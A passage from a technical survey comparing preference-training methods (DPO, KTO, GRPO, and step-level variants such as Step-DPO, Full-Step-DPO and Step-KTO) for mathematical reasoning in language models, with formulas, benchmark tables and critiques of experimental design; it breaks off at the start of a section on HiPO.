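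$$\hat r(y) = \beta \sum_h \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h \mid s_h)}.$$

The multi-turn versions of DPO and KTO use this sum, which skips the interpreter's tokens. The single-turn versions treat those tokens as if the model had written them. The multi-turn loss leads to the optimal policy only if the same code always produces the same output. If the model interacts with a random simulation or a person instead, the derivation leaves an extra term that depends on the response the model received.

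The table shows accuracy in per cent, with GSM8K before the slash and MATH after it.

| Method | Gemma 1.1 7B | CodeGemma 1.1 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 77.5 / 46.1 | 77.3 / 46.4 | 77.8 / 42.7 | 84.1 / 51.0 | 79.2 / 46.6 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 79.2 / 47.3 | 78.8 / 48.4 | 79.8 / 43.7 | 84.2 / 52.6 | 80.5 / 48.0 |
| Single-turn DPO | 81.7 / 48.9 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 81.5 / 49.0 |
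| Single-turn KTO | 80.6 / 49.0 | 80.2 / 48.6 | 81.3 / 46.3 | 85.4 / 52.9 | 81.9 / 49.2 |
| Multi-turn DPO | 83.9 / 51.2 | 81.5 / 50.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 | 86.3 / 54.5 | 83.5 / 50.8 |
| Multi-turn KTO | 82.1 / 49.5 | 81.6 / 49.6 | 81.7 / 46.7 | 86.1 / 54.5 | 82.9 / 50.1 |

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning gained about 1.4 points on each test, and multi-turn DPO gained 4.3. Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference to the wrong solutions, which only DPO and KTO train on. They add that the SFT stage was already a kind of rejection sampling, so the models had learned much of what they could from imitation.

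KTO's advantage over DPO in the Eurus study doesn't appear here. On average, multi-turn DPO beats multi-turn KTO by 0.6 points on GSM8K and 0.8 on MATH, while single-turn KTO beats single-turn DPO by 0.4 and 0.2. The largest difference on MATH between the multi-turn versions, 1.7 points for Gemma 1.1, is less than two standard errors. The comparison may also favour DPO slightly, because the team tuned the settings for DPO and mostly reused them for KTO, with a learning rate less than a tenth of what KTO's inventors recommend. The team also trained KTO on one right and one wrong solution per problem, so it couldn't benefit from its ability to use unpaired data.

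DPO beat SFT on both tests for all four models, whereas in the Eurus study it lowered MATH accuracy. Xiong and colleagues credit fresh solutions and a small learning rate. When they raised the rate to $10^{-6}$, the model's reasoning collapsed after a few updates. But the Eurus team's rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ was close to the $4 \times 10^{-7}$ that worked for Xiong and colleagues' first two models, so the learning rate alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The amount of training may matter too. Xiong and colleagues kept the checkpoint that did best on a held-out set, usually after 150 to 600 updates, or at most about 19,000 pairs. The Eurus solvers trained on 560,000 pairs that other models had written.

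### What the rounds added

Gemma 1.1's GSM8K accuracy rose from 77.5% to 81.5%, then 82.5%, then 83.9% over the three rounds of multi-turn DPO. Its MATH accuracy rose from 46.1% to 49.1%, then 49.7%, then 51.2%. Each round also used new problems, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from fresh solutions and how much from more problems.

Changing the reference model made a larger difference. With the original SFT model as the reference throughout, Gemma 1.1 finished at 79.9% on GSM8K and 48.0% on MATH. Replacing the reference with the latest policy in each round gave 83.9% and 51.2%. When the reference is updated, DPO limits only how far the policy moves in each round, not its total distance from the starting model. In chat, a large total distance can let the policy exploit an unreliable reward, but an answer checker is harder to exploit.

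However, reducing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01, which lets the model move further from the reference model within a round, gave the best result after the first round but a worse one after the third (81.7% on GSM8K). Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model's solutions became too similar, leaving less to learn from in later rounds. The share of correct solutions also rose from 47% to 76% during training, which left fewer incorrect ones to contrast with them.

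This loss of variety may explain why results were better when some solutions came from the previous model, making the data recent but not strictly on-policy. This mixture reached 51.2% on MATH. When the current policy generated all 30 solutions, the final score was 49.5%, and accuracy stopped improving in the third round.

MATH accuracy rose from 49.2% with 6 sampled solutions per problem to 51.2% with 12, and did not improve further with 30. The share of problems with at least one correct solution kept rising, from 60% with 6 samples to 83% with 12 and 92.5% with 30.

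The experiment also helps explain conflicting results on the likelihood term that Pang and colleagues added to DPO. In the main setup, the term lowered Gemma 1.1's final accuracy by 2.2 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH, although it kept correct solutions more likely. When Xiong and colleagues started instead from a model with only 100 steps of SFT, the term raised accuracy after one round by 3.2 points on GSM8K and 2.2 on MATH. They conclude that it helps when the starting model has learned too little from SFT. The main Llama-2-70B run fits this, since it started without SFT on the task's solutions, but the term also helped that model after SFT.

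Preference training made the model more reliable without extending the range of problems it could solve. Pass@N improved only for small N, and beyond 16 samples all the models performed about equally. Best-of-N with a good judge would therefore add less to the trained model than to the SFT model.

### Qwen2.5-Math: one reward model, three uses

Xiong and colleagues used only an answer checker. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a recipe from Alibaba that also uses a reward model to select solutions for SFT, to supply part of the reward in reinforcement learning, and to pick answers at test time. The solvers have 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters.

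To train the reward model, Yang and colleagues collected six solutions to each of 618,000 English and Chinese problems and labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer. They discarded problems whose six solutions all had the same label. This could have left mostly easy problems, so they added solutions from models of other sizes and earlier versions. For a problem with $k$ correct solutions, the loss averages the Bradley-Terry loss over all $k(6-k)$ correct-incorrect pairs. They wanted the model to judge the reasoning as well as the answer, but it is still an outcome reward model because its labels came only from final answers.

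The SFT data came from repeated rejection sampling. The best current solver wrote many solutions to each problem. Where an answer key existed, the team kept top-ranked solutions with the right answer. For synthetic problems without a key, a weighted majority vote chose the most plausible answer, and the reward model picked the best solutions that reached it. This produced 2.5 million solutions. A better solver then supplied data for a better reward model, and the loop ran again. Retraining the reward model is sensible because many reward models become less reliable when problem difficulty or solution format changes, as Liu and colleagues report.

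For reinforcement learning, the team kept 66,000 problems that their SFT models solved in two to five of eight attempts. They combined the reward model's score $r_m$ with the checker's mark $c$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong):

$$r = \sigma(0.5\, r_m) + (c - 1).$$

A right solution gets a reward between 0 and 1, and a wrong one between −1 and 0. With a reward model score of $r_m = 2$, the reward is 0.73 for a right answer and −0.27 for a wrong one. With $r_m = -2$, the rewards are 0.27 and −0.73. The policy therefore can't gain by replacing a right solution with a wrong one that the reward model scores highly. The reward model only affects the ranking among right solutions and among wrong ones.

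At test time, the reward model picked one of eight solutions. The table shows accuracy on MATH and the average over seven English-language tests, all without Python.

| Solver | MATH, one solution | MATH, majority of 8 | MATH, reward model's choice | Average, one solution | Average, majority of 8 | Average, reward model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 75.8 | 80.3 | 83.9 | 56.9 | 60.6 | 64.5 |
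| 7B | 83.6 | 87.1 | 88.5 | 62.9 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| 72B | 85.9 | 88.6 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 70.2 | 70.8 |

The reward model's average lead over majority voting shrinks from 3.9 points with the smallest solver to 0.6 with the largest. All three solvers used the same reward model, so the smallest had the most to gain from it. On multiple-choice science questions, the 72-billion-parameter solver did worse with the reward model (80.1%) than with a single solution (80.8%) or majority voting (84.9%).

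Selection helped most on hard problems. With Python, the 7-billion-parameter solver got 6 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME right with one attempt. A majority vote over 64 solutions raised this to 13, and picking the solution that the reward model scored highest raised it to 21. When correct solutions are rare, the correct answer can easily lose a vote, but the reward model only has to score one correct solution above all the incorrect ones.

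Yang and colleagues measure the benefit of only one of the three uses, selection at test time. They give no scores for SFT without reward-model selection, or for the solvers before reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter solver scored 8.5 points higher on MATH than its predecessor, but the team had also changed the base model and expanded its pretraining data.

The scores after selection may also understate how good the reward model is. The solver has already trained on solutions the reward model ranked highly, so an error in the ranking could affect both the solutions and the choice among them. The answer checker limits this during reinforcement learning, but it can't correct the choices for synthetic problems without known answers.

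### How GRPO works

Yang and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) describes it as a dominant method for training with checked answers. For each problem, the policy writes a group of $G$ solutions, and a checker gives each one a reward $r_i$. GRPO converts the rewards into advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

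$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}.$$

For the cookie problem, with three right solutions and five wrong ones, each right solution has an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.77. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, so it doesn't need to train that model.

The policy then maximises

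$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of token $t$ in solution $i$ divided by its probability when the policy wrote the solution. The clipping function keeps this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, training stops raising the probability of a token in a correct solution once it is 20% more likely than before, and stops lowering the probability of a token in a wrong solution once it is 20% less likely. DPO has no such limit on each token, and its updates shrink only as the gap between the two solutions grows.

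GRPO gives every token in a solution the same advantage. As *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) points out, it can therefore reinforce or suppress whole solutions but doesn't identify which tokens caused the result. In a wrong solution, it lowers the probability of the correct steps before the first mistake and of the mistake itself, as DPO does.

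### GRPO and DPO on the same solutions

On the first update, DPO and GRPO are almost the same method. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ solutions are right, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of solution $i$. DPO starts with equal weight on every pair. Summed over all right-wrong pairs, its update moves in the direction

$$(G-k)\sum_{\text{right}} g_i \;-\; k\sum_{\text{wrong}} g_i.$$

GRPO's advantages are $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ for right solutions and $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$ for wrong ones. If we ignore the division by length, its update is the expression above divided by $\sqrt{k(G-k)}$. Both methods therefore move the policy in the same direction on a given problem, and differ only in how much weight they give each problem.

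The next table compares the first push on each of the eight cookie solutions. Only ratios within a row matter, because each method has its own scale and learning rate.

| Method | Each of 3 right | Each of 5 wrong | Each solution if all 8 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| DPO on all 15 pairs | +5 | −3 | no pairs |
| GRPO | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |
| KTO with equal weights | +1 | −1 | +1 |

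GRPO can't learn from a group of solutions with identical marks, and DPO can't form a pair from one, because both methods need solutions with different marks. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) shows how a fixed budget of eight solutions per problem wastes samples this way. All eight solutions to a hard problem may be wrong, while easy problems get more attempts than they need.

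Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is also closer to GRPO than the table suggests. For solutions fresh from the policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[c(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[c(y)],$$

where $c$ is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The right-hand side is the gradient of pass@1. On average, one small update on only the correct solutions thus moves the policy directly towards higher accuracy. Subtracting the group mean, as GRPO does, keeps that average direction for each problem but usually reduces the noise. So wrong solutions aren't essential as long as every update uses a fresh batch. They matter more in the usual form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which runs many updates on one batch. Pang and colleagues found that such training raised the probability of wrong solutions nearly as much as that of right ones.

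DPO and GRPO also diverge as training continues. DPO can keep using old pairs or pairs from other models, and it compares the policy with a reference model. GRPO discards each group of solutions after a few updates and samples again. Most of this difference disappears if DPO gets new solutions often enough. This fits Lanchantin and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct experiment, in which GRPO performed about as well as DPO with fresh or recently refreshed solutions.

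*Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports a similar result on following precise instructions that a program can check, rather than on mathematics. DPO on previously collected pairs scored 80.0%, about the same as the SFT model's 80.2%. DPO on fresh responses reached 86.1%, and reinforcement learning 85.8%. Reinforcement learning followed by DPO on fresh responses reached 89.6%, higher than either method alone.

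Comparisons with plain SFT are less consistent. In *GRPO and Reflection Reward for Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math base model scored 58.6% on MATH-500. SFT raised this to 66.2% and GRPO alone to 73.8%, but GRPO after SFT gave 57.6%. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, SFT scored 58.2% and GRPO 54.6%. The reward also included points for format and for reflecting on the solution, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of checked answers.

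### DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning: Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an Allen Institute for AI recipe that applies SFT, DPO and a modified GRPO in turn. The institute released the data and intermediate models, and the scores after each stage show where the gains came from. The table gives accuracy for the "Think" models, which write long reasoning before answering.

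| After | 7B MATH | 7B AIME 2024 | 7B AIME 2025 | 32B MATH | 32B AIME 2024 | 32B AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 94.4 | 69.6 | 57.6 | 95.6 | 73.5 | 66.2 |
| DPO | 92.4 | 74.6 | 62.7 | 95.9 | 76.0 | 70.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 95.1 | 71.6 | 64.6 | 96.1 | 76.8 | 72.5 |
| Longer reinforcement learning | – | – | – | 96.2 | 80.6 | 78.1 |

DPO added 2.5 to 5.1 points on the AIME exams but lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH score by 2 points. The first reinforcement learning run added less and lowered that model's AIME 2024 score by 3 points. Extending the run on the larger model from 750 to 2,300 steps added another 4 to 6 points on AIME, and accuracy was still improving when the team ran out of compute.

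The DPO pairs were neither on-policy nor checked for correctness. For each of 200,000 prompts, of which about a tenth were mathematics, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred response and Qwen3 with 0.6 billion the rejected one. Ettinger and colleagues call this delta learning, because the useful signal lies in the difference between the two responses. They tested the idea on a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model:

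| | Average of ten tests | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo after SFT | 70.3 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
| More SFT on the preferred responses | 64.5 | 61.0 | 52.8 |
| DPO on preferred and rejected responses | 72.9 | 75.7 | 66.3 |

Training Olmo to imitate the larger Qwen model's responses made it worse, although the Qwen model itself averaged 83.2%. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that Olmo's SFT data were already better than these responses. Olmo improved when much weaker responses were added to the same data for contrast. This is stronger evidence for learning from contrasts than the comparison by Xiong and colleagues, because here imitation alone made the model worse.

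They also ran reinforcement learning with and without DPO before it. The SFT model averaged 70.1%. DPO alone raised this to 72.7%, reinforcement learning alone to 71.9%, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning to 74.1%. Each result comes from one evaluation run. The comparison between DPO and reinforcement learning is also uneven, since DPO drew on responses from a stronger model while reinforcement learning used Olmo's own. The more useful finding is that reinforcement learning could still improve the model after DPO. On tests that the training targeted directly, the SFT model caught up with the DPO model but never finished ahead.

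The reinforcement-learning stage changes GRPO in several ways that follow from the formulas above. It removes groups with identical rewards and samples more problems until the batch is full. It drops the KL penalty, as many recent recipes do, and lets a token's probability rise further before clipping. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation, which gave extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solved. For the smaller model, the team filtered out problems that the model solved more than 62.5% of the time, the same five-in-eight limit that the Qwen2.5-Math team used.

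### Fresh or borrowed solutions

The evidence for on-policy data is mixed. Lanchantin and colleagues and the Apertus team got much better results when the policy generated its own solutions, and the Eurus team had trouble with preference pairs from other models. But Olmo 3 improved when trained on pairs that came entirely from Qwen models.

This may be partly because different kinds of model wrote the right and wrong Eurus solutions, so the policy could separate them by style. Both responses in each Olmo pair came from the same model family, so style was probably a weaker clue, though the difference in model size could still make their styles differ. The Olmo team also tuned the learning rate and the amount of data, after finding that DPO works best when stopped early.

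Fresh and borrowed solutions may also improve different things. When Xiong and colleagues trained models on the models' own solutions, pass@N did not improve for N above 16. Olmo's pass@N on AIME rose after DPO on borrowed solutions, which Ettinger and colleagues interpret as an expansion of what the model can solve. The difference may arise because another model's solutions can include approaches that the policy never tries. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since the two experiments used different models and tasks.

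### Where other recipes use DPO

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes training with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with checked answers. Its 32-billion-parameter model switched to GRPO, which removed the need for a reward model. Olmo 3 also used all three stages, but Ettinger and colleagues note that most recent teams building reasoning models had left out preference training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, also says developers often skip preference training when a program can check the answers. It says methods such as DPO shape "taste well and correctness poorly".

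The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) follows this simpler pattern, with SFT followed by a variant of GRPO on tasks with programmatic checks. The team avoided a trained reward model because its errors could dominate the training signal. Qwen2.5-Math, by contrast, used a reward model to rank solutions with the same mark. Neither team measured how much difference a reward model made or would have made, so the two recipes don't settle whether training one for this stage is worthwhile.

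Reward models remain useful where no program can check the answer. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses one to improve open-ended responses, with reinforcement learning instead of DPO so that the reward applies to the policy's current output rather than a fixed set of pairs. It still excluded prompts with complex instructions because the reward model couldn't score them reliably.

Developers also use DPO to control response length. Ettinger and colleagues trained a separate "Instruct" version of Olmo 3 that answers without a long reasoning trace. They adjusted the lengths of the responses in its DPO pairs to favour concise answers, and report that reinforcement learning then improved the model while keeping its answers brief. Using DPO to shorten the reasoning itself is riskier, because training a model to prefer short chains can make its reasoning worse, as *ChainPrune* describes.

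## Marking steps instead of whole solutions: Step-DPO, Full-Step-DPO and Step-KTO

DPO, KTO and GRPO apply the same outcome label to every step of a solution, including the correct steps before a mistake. Several later methods label individual steps instead. The reported gains over plain DPO or KTO are mostly small, and these methods often change more than the labels, so it is hard to know how much the step labels contribute.

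### A ten-step solution with one mistake

Suppose a solver writes a ten-step solution whose seventh step is wrong, and the last three steps build on the mistake. The final answer is wrong, so the checker marks the whole solution wrong. The log-probability of the solution is a sum over its steps,

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \log \pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i}),$$

and DPO pushes down all ten terms with the same strength. If the steps are equally long, 60% of the push falls on the six sound steps and only 10% on the mistake. The last three steps may even be valid deductions from a false premise.

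Liu and colleagues suggest that preferences between whole solutions may be insufficient for multi-step reasoning because they don't address credit assignment, the problem of working out which step is at fault.

Outcome labels do contain some of this information. If the solver wrote many solutions with the same first six steps and half succeeded, the upward and downward pushes on those six steps would roughly cancel. Most of the remaining push would fall on the seventh step, where the right and wrong solutions diverge. But two solutions sampled separately rarely share six steps word for word, and DPO often trains on only a few pairs per problem. Accurate step labels can therefore save a lot of sampling.

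### Step-DPO: a wrong step against a corrected one

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, compare two single steps that follow the same correct beginning. If the first mistake is in step $k$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})}\right),$$

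where $s_l$ is the wrong step and $s_w$ a corrected one. The six sound steps in the example appear only as context, so the loss does not penalise them. It ignores steps eight to ten.

To build the data, the solver answers problems in numbered steps, and a program keeps the solutions with wrong final answers. GPT-4 or a person finds the first mistake in each. The solver then writes new continuations from the last correct step before the mistake, and the first step of a continuation that reaches the right answer becomes $s_w$. Because a right answer can follow from a faulty step, GPT-4 or a person may also have to check this replacement. The process produced about 10,000 pairs.

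Step-DPO raised MATH accuracy from 54.8% to 55.8% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model after SFT, and from 61.7% to 64.7% for the 72-billion-parameter version. Lai and colleagues suspect that larger models have more ability left for the method to bring out. Gains on GSM8K were at most 1.6 points.

In a direct comparison with 5,000 training examples, plain DPO scored 55.0% on the smaller model and Step-DPO scored 55.8%. On the larger model, the scores were 62.5% and 64.1%. Each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so Step-DPO's lead on the smaller model could easily be chance, and its lead on the larger model is only suggestive. Step-DPO also scored higher with replacement steps written by the solver than with ones written by GPT-4 (55.8% against 55.1%). That difference could easily be chance too, but it agrees with the evidence that DPO benefits from the policy's own solutions.

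Step-DPO still uses DPO's loss, so the corrected step can become less likely during training, just as whole solutions can.

*Step-Controlled DPO* avoids the search for the first mistake by generating wrong solutions that start to err at a chosen step.

### Full-Step-DPO: a weight for every step

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, object that Step-DPO throws away useful steps, and describe it as closer to a way of building data than a new loss. Their method keeps pairs of whole solutions but weights each step in DPO's gradient:

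$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)\Big[\sum_i a_i^w\, g_i^w - \sum_i a_i^l\, g_i^l\Big],$$

$$a_i^w = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}}, \qquad a_i^l = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}}.$$

Here $g_i^w$ and $g_i^l$ are the gradients of the log-probability of step $i$ in the right and the wrong solution. The step's score $r_i$, between 0 and 1, comes from a process reward model, and $\gamma$ sets how much the scores matter. Training raises the probability of a step in the right solution more when its score is high, and lowers the probability of a step in the wrong solution more when its score is low.

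The scorer needs no step labels from people or GPT-4. Xu and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each problem and labeled every step by whether its solution reached the correct final answer. All ten steps in the example would get a label of 0, including the six sound ones. Like the token-level verifier of 2021, the scorer can still learn to distinguish sound steps from faulty ones, because steps similar to the sound ones also occur in correct solutions.

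The resulting score reflects where a solution seems to be heading more than whether a step is valid. In one problem, Mike spends $224.87 on car parts and decides not to buy three CDs. Two solutions included a step that correctly calculated the price of the CDs as $13.74. The step scored 0.36 in a solution that called this "the total cost of the CD's he didn't buy" and then added it to the total. It scored 0.74 in a solution that described it as what he "would have spent" and left it out of the total.

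Xu and colleagues chose $\gamma = 0.5$, so the largest weight in a solution is at most $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65, times the smallest. Even if the six sound steps in the example scored a perfect 1 and the last four scored 0, the sound steps would still receive 48% of the downward push, compared with 60% under plain DPO. A larger $\gamma$ would concentrate the push on the worst step, but accuracy fell when $\gamma$ was too high or too low.

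The weights also add up to one for each solution. Plain DPO tends to give a long solution a larger total update than a short one, and this normalisation removes that difference whatever the step scores are.

The table shows accuracy in per cent, with MATH before the slash and GSM8K after it.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral 7B | 28.2 / 77.7 | 24.8 / 70.7 | 28.9 / 79.6 | 30.5 / 81.4 |
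| Llama 3 8B, after SFT | 32.6 / 78.5 | 23.4 / 62.3 | 31.8 / 80.1 | 35.0 / 82.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, after SFT | 51.7 / 86.4 | 51.7 / 87.3 | 52.9 / 86.6 | 53.2 / 87.9 |
| Qwen2 7B, after SFT | 53.9 / 88.3 | 20.0 / 27.3 | 54.9 / 88.4 | 55.4 / 89.3 |

Plain DPO lowered the Mistral model's score by 3.4 points on MATH and 7.0 on GSM8K, and the Qwen2 model's performance collapsed. But Lai and colleagues had trained the same Qwen2 model with plain DPO and seen a slight gain on MATH. Their main experiments used $\beta = 0.4$, while Xu and colleagues used 0.05, which lets the policy move much further from the reference model. Xu and colleagues also formed 16 pairs per problem. If each team trained its DPO baseline with its usual settings, those settings probably explain the collapse better than the lack of step labels does.

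Full-Step-DPO beat Step-DPO in all eight comparisons, but its largest leads on MATH, 1.6 and 3.2 points, were on the Mistral and Llama models. For those two, Xu and colleagues ran Step-DPO on pairs that Lai and colleagues had released, so the steps came from other models. On the other two models, the MATH leads were 0.3 and 0.5 points, well within the noise.

### The same scorer for training and selection

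Xu and colleagues also used their scorer for best-of-N, ranking each solution by its lowest step score. Their results allow a rare comparison of preference training and best-of-N selection starting from the same solver.

| MetaMath-Mistral 7B | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| One solution, before training | 28.2 | 77.7 |
| One solution, after Full-Step-DPO | 30.5 | 81.4 |
| Majority vote of 8, before training | 32.4 | 81.3 |
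| Scorer's choice of 8, before training | 33.2 | 84.3 |
| Scorer's choice of 15, after Full-Step-DPO | 34.2 | 85.3 |

Using the scorer to choose among eight solutions helped more than using it to train the solver, though it took eight times as much sampling on every new problem. Combining the two gave the highest scores, but also used almost twice as many samples. For the trained DeepSeekMath and Qwen2 models, majority voting did better on GSM8K than choosing with the scorer, which fits the earlier pattern that reward models help strong solvers less.

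### Step-KTO: step marks added to the outcome mark

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Step-KTO*, keep KTO's loss on whole solutions and add a second loss of the same form for single steps:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} + \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_s - v(x, s_h)\big],$$

$$v(x,s_h) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,s_h) - z_0)\big) & \text{if step } s_h \text{ is right} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,s_h))\big) & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

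Here $r_\theta(x,s_h)$ is the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's probability for one step, $z_0$ is a KL baseline calculated for steps, and $\lambda_s$ is whichever weight applies.

In the ten-step example, the outcome mark pushes all ten steps down, while the step marks push the first six up and the seventh down. With $\beta = 0.1$, equal weights and a step loss summed over steps, each push has a strength of 0.025 at the start of training. The pushes cancel on the six correct steps and add up to 0.05 on the mistake. If the step loss is averaged over steps instead, they cancel only partially.

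In Step-KTO, a program checks the final answer, and a prompted Llama 3.1 70B model that can see a reference solution marks the steps. The solver, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after SFT, wrote eight solutions per problem in each of three rounds. Lin, Jin and colleagues gave every method at most two right-wrong pairs per problem, so KTO couldn't benefit from unpaired solutions. They compared Step-KTO with plain KTO, Step-DPO and Iterative RPO, which adds a likelihood term to the DPO loss and which Pang and colleagues had tested on Llama 2. The table shows MATH-500 accuracy in per cent. The starting accuracy was 53.4%.

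| Method | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 55.0 | 54.0 | 53.8 |
| Step-DPO | 56.8 | – | – |
| Iterative RPO | 58.2 | 57.2 | 55.4 |
| KTO | 56.2 | 59.4 | 60.6 |
| Step-KTO | 59.4 | 63.6 | 63.2 |

Step-KTO's first-round lead is 16 problems over KTO, 13 over Step-DPO and 6 over Iterative RPO. Treating the samples as independent gives the difference between two such scores a standard error of about 3 points, or 15 problems. Step-KTO also led KTO by 21 problems in the second round and 13 in the third, but each round starts from the model the previous one produced, so these aren't three separate confirmations.

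The other tests are too small to settle the question. On 40 problems from a 2023 American contest, Step-KTO's accuracy fell from 35.0% to 22.5% in the first round, then rose to 47.5% by the third, compared with 35.0% for KTO in that round. The two methods each solved five of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME. On two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, Step-KTO solved only three and five more MATH-500 problems than KTO after one round.

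KTO kept improving over the three rounds while Iterative RPO declined, which left KTO 5.2 points ahead. Lin, Jin and colleagues gave the likelihood term a weight of 0.2, compared with 1 in Pang and colleagues' experiments. They also used one learning rate for all methods, so either baseline might have done better with different settings.

### Faulty steps behind right answers

Step marks might also improve reasoning in ways that final-answer accuracy doesn't show. Lin, Jin and colleagues had another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, look for the first mistake in each MATH-500 solution with a correct final answer. It found one in 27.3% of these solutions from the model before training. After three rounds of training, the share was 19.9% with Step-KTO and 21.1% with KTO.

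KTO, which uses only outcome labels, accounts for 6.2 of the 7.4 points, so most of the improvement came without step marks. The remaining 1.2 points are a tiny difference, with about 63 flawed solutions out of 316 for Step-KTO and 64 out of 303 for KTO. The measurement also depends on QwQ, which can miss mistakes or report ones that aren't there.

### Where the step labels come from

A model almost nine times the size of the solver provides Step-KTO's step marks, while the KTO baseline learned from final-answer marks. Part of Step-KTO's gain may therefore come from the larger model's knowledge, and Step-DPO's use of GPT-4 raises the same concern.

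Labels based only on the answer key avoid it. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GPO*, estimate how each step changes the solver's chance of success. They sample four continuations after every step and let $Q_i$ be the share that reaches the right answer after step $i$. The step's advantage is

$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}.$$

GPO picks the step with the largest advantage, the one that most improved the chance of success, and samples new continuations from there. For DPO, it pairs a right continuation with a wrong one, so the two solutions share everything up to that step. Yu and colleagues also prove that DPO on pairs of single steps, ranked by advantage, has the same optimum as imitating the reference model's steps with each weighted by $e^{A_i/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a step that raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points would count 7.4 times as much as one that leaves it unchanged.

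On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek R1, GPO raised MATH-500 accuracy from 82.4% to 86.8% with DPO and from 77.2% to 79.6% with KTO, averaged over three training runs. With PPO, restarting from the step GPO selected gave 87.9%, compared with 79.9% from a random step.

The starting score weakens this evidence. Yu and colleagues measured 71.6% for the model before training, and none of their trained versions reached DeepSeek's official figure of 92.8% for the original model. Their single-answer test setup may have lowered the original model's score, in which case training could have improved how it finishes or presents its answers as well as its reasoning.

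*Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) also ranks steps by the final answers they lead to, but finds those answers with a tree search. It trains a small value model alongside the policy to guide step-by-step search at test time. Another option is to mark the steps with a process reward model, as *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does for its Step-DPO baseline.

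Most of these comparisons also come from the teams that invented the winning method. Step-DPO looks weaker when other teams run it. Xu and colleagues found that it lowered MATH accuracy on one of four models, and it scored below Iterative RPO in the Step-KTO experiment. *MDPO* (Lin, 2025) reports training Qwen2-7B-Instruct on pairs of whole solutions, pairs of continuations after an unreliable step, and pairs of calculations. Accuracy on MATH rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, compared with 55.1% for Step-DPO and 54.6% for plain DPO. But the method also replaces DPO's implicit reward with a length-normalised one that needs no reference model, so the finer pairs may explain only part of the gain.

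### Hierarchical and iterative versions from 2026

Kachroo, Caraeni and colleagues (2026), in *HiPO*, divide each response into a restated question, the reasoning and the answer. The loss is a weighted sum of DPO losses for the three segments and the whole response:

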